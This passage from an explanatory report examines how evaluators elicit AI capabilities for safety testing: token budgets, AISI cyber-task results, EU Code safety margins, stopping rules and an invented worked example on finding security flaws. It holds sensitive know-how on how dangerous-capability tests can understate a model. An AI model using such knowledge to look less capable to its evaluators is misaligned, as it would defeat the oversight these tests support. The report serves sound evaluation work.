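The Future of Life Institute lists elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, and some of the models, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, came out before the Code did.

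### Comparable scores or the highest score

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model with the same simple protocol or to push each one as far as their resources allow. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, giving every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

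The cap makes results comparable over time and keeps the test from becoming too easy. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Longer tasks would make the test hard enough without hiding any of the models' ability, but evaluators have to build them and pay experts to attempt them.

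The argument for using the strongest elicitation the budget allows is that a safety test needs an upper estimate of the model's capability. An attacker won't stop at 2.5 million tokens, so a low score under that cap could make a dangerous model look safe. The EU Code takes this approach by requiring evaluators to match the elicitation of people who might misuse the model.

A fixed protocol can also distort the comparisons between models that it is meant to keep fair. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

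But strong elicitation has a similar weakness, because the score depends partly on the evaluator's skill and money. If this year's model scores ten points more than last year's, the evaluators may simply have become better at prompting. The International Network recommends marking answers the same way every time while letting prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. Consistent marking removes one source of confusion but doesn't settle how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation.

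NIST supports both approaches. Its voluntary testing programme, launched in 2026, evaluates models on the same unpublished data, with the same metrics and scoring. In August 2026, NIST also released a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

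### Reporting a curve over budgets

An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting how the score changes with the budget. AISI does this for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, by plotting the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens used, along with the range across runs. Readers can compare the models at 2.5 million tokens and take an upper estimate from the highest token count plotted.

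The main drawback is that the evaluator has to pay for the largest budget. AISI reported an average of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $7,000 for one model, which is a small sum for a leading developer but a large one for many university groups. Testing five scaffolds would require a curve for each and cost about $35,000.

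A curve of scores against token budgets shows only the effect of the budget. A model's score may level off at ten million tokens because the model has reached its limit or because its scaffold keeps it repeating the same mistake. Evaluators need to test a second scaffold to tell which, so they still have to search for better methods when they report a curve.

### Safety margins for methods found later

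Someone may discover a better prompt or tool soon after a developer finishes its tests. Developers can allow for this with a *safety margin*, which means acting as if the model were somewhat more capable than it appeared. The European Commission's Code requires one and mentions under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The developer must describe the margin to the AI Office, along with foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

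Past gains can suggest how large a margin to allow, but they vary widely. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by 30 points, whereas METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent added 8 points on a different set of tasks. A margin of 8 points would have been far too small for the earlier model. A margin based on the gain from the step-by-step prompt would miss the effects of larger budgets and better tools on a current reasoning model. The most useful comparison is with a recent model that gained from the kinds of methods the evaluator hasn't yet tried.

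The margin should also depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again and restrict it if a new method proves dangerous. The Code requires an update if a change in tools or computing power, or an advance in evaluation methods, seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. It also requires one at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. So the margin for such a model mainly has to cover the time until the next assessment. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't take it back, and the margin has to cover whatever people discover for as long as they use it.

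A developer can also treat a threshold as crossed whenever its tests fail to rule that out. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. After several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. This approach makes weak elicitation less dangerous because an inconclusive test leads to more caution, but the developer may sometimes restrict a model that is less capable than it feared.

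### When to stop trying

An evaluator can stop eliciting once a model has crossed the threshold, because further elicitation won't change the decision. If the model stays below it, the evaluator needs another reason to stop.

Evaluators could stop once they have matched the resources of a likely attacker, but this can be impossible in practice. The European Commission's Code, in its rules on protecting models from theft, describes a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If such a group spent that money on using a model instead, it could pay for roughly 100,000 attempts at $10 each. An evaluator with a budget for 700 attempts has to extrapolate from those results.

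Another possibility is to stop when new prompts no longer help. Suppose the evaluator has tried *n* prompts, and the next one is no more likely to be good than the others. Each of the *n* + 1 prompts is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next one sets a new record is

1 / (n + 1).

After 14 prompts, the chance that the next one will beat all the earlier ones is about 7%, and after 99 it is 1%. These figures apply only if the next prompt is of the same kind. Someone who had tried 99 ways of asking for an immediate answer in 2021 would have estimated a 1% chance of improvement and missed step-by-step reasoning.

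A stopping rule is most informative when the evaluator also lists the kinds of methods they did not try. Writing the rule down before the test prevents the evaluator from stopping as soon as the result is convenient.

### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator tests an invented model, Model A, on 700 computer programs. Each has 1,000 lines and one security flaw, and the model has to give the number of the flawed line. The evaluator reports the following protocol:

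| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | 5 programs for first experiments, 195 for choosing a prompt, 500 for the final scores |
| Prompts tried | 14, including the plain one, with all 14 tuning scores in an appendix |
| Settings | Exact model version and provider, high reasoning effort, temperature 1.0, safeguards off |
| Marking | Correct if the line number matches exactly |
| Tools and feedback | None |
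| Not tried | Agents, search, fine-tuning |

These are the results on the 500 final programs:

| Method | Score (%) | 95% margin (points) | Tokens per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one answer | 41 | ±4 | 11,000 | $0.03 |
| Best of the 14 prompts, one answer | 48 | ±4 | 13,000 | $0.05 |
| Most common of 20 answers, best prompt | 56 | ±4 | 260,000 | $1.00 |
| At least one of the 20 answers correct (pass@20) | 79 | ±4 | 260,000 | $1.00 |

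Choosing the prompt cost about another $140. The evaluator picked the best of 14 prompts using separate programs, so the selection does not inflate the final scores. The margins of error come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/500). NIST has shown that more elaborate statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely.

The elicitation gap is 15 points (56 − 41) at 260,000 tokens per program, with a margin of about ±6, for a user who needs a single answer. It is 38 points for a user who can check all 20 answers.

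A software company that wants to find flaws in its own code can expect to find about 41% of them with a plain prompt, if its programs resemble those in the test. Voting finds 8 more flaws per 100 programs than the best single prompt and costs $95 more, or about $12 for each extra flaw. If the company's engineers can check up to 20 suggested lines per program, the 79% figure is more relevant. But every program in the test had exactly one flaw, so the company can't tell how often the model would flag sound code.

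**A researcher comparing models** might find that Model B scored 45% on the same programs with the same plain prompt. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error of about ±6 points, so these scores alone don't show which model is better, although a program-by-program comparison might. If Model B's developer had reported only a score from a vote over 64 answers, the researcher would have no comparable score for Model A.

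**A safety evaluator** would look at the 79%, because an attacker can test each suggested line by trying to exploit it. Luck explains very little of that score, since 20 different random guesses would include the right line only 2% of the time. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can find the flaw in 85% of the programs. The upper end of the margin, 83%, is below that threshold, but the evaluator gave the model no tools and did no fine-tuning. A gain of 8 points, like the one METR measured for GPT-4, would bring the score to 87%, so the developer can't conclude from this report that the model is below the threshold. It can pay for a test with an agent and a larger budget, or introduce the safeguards now.
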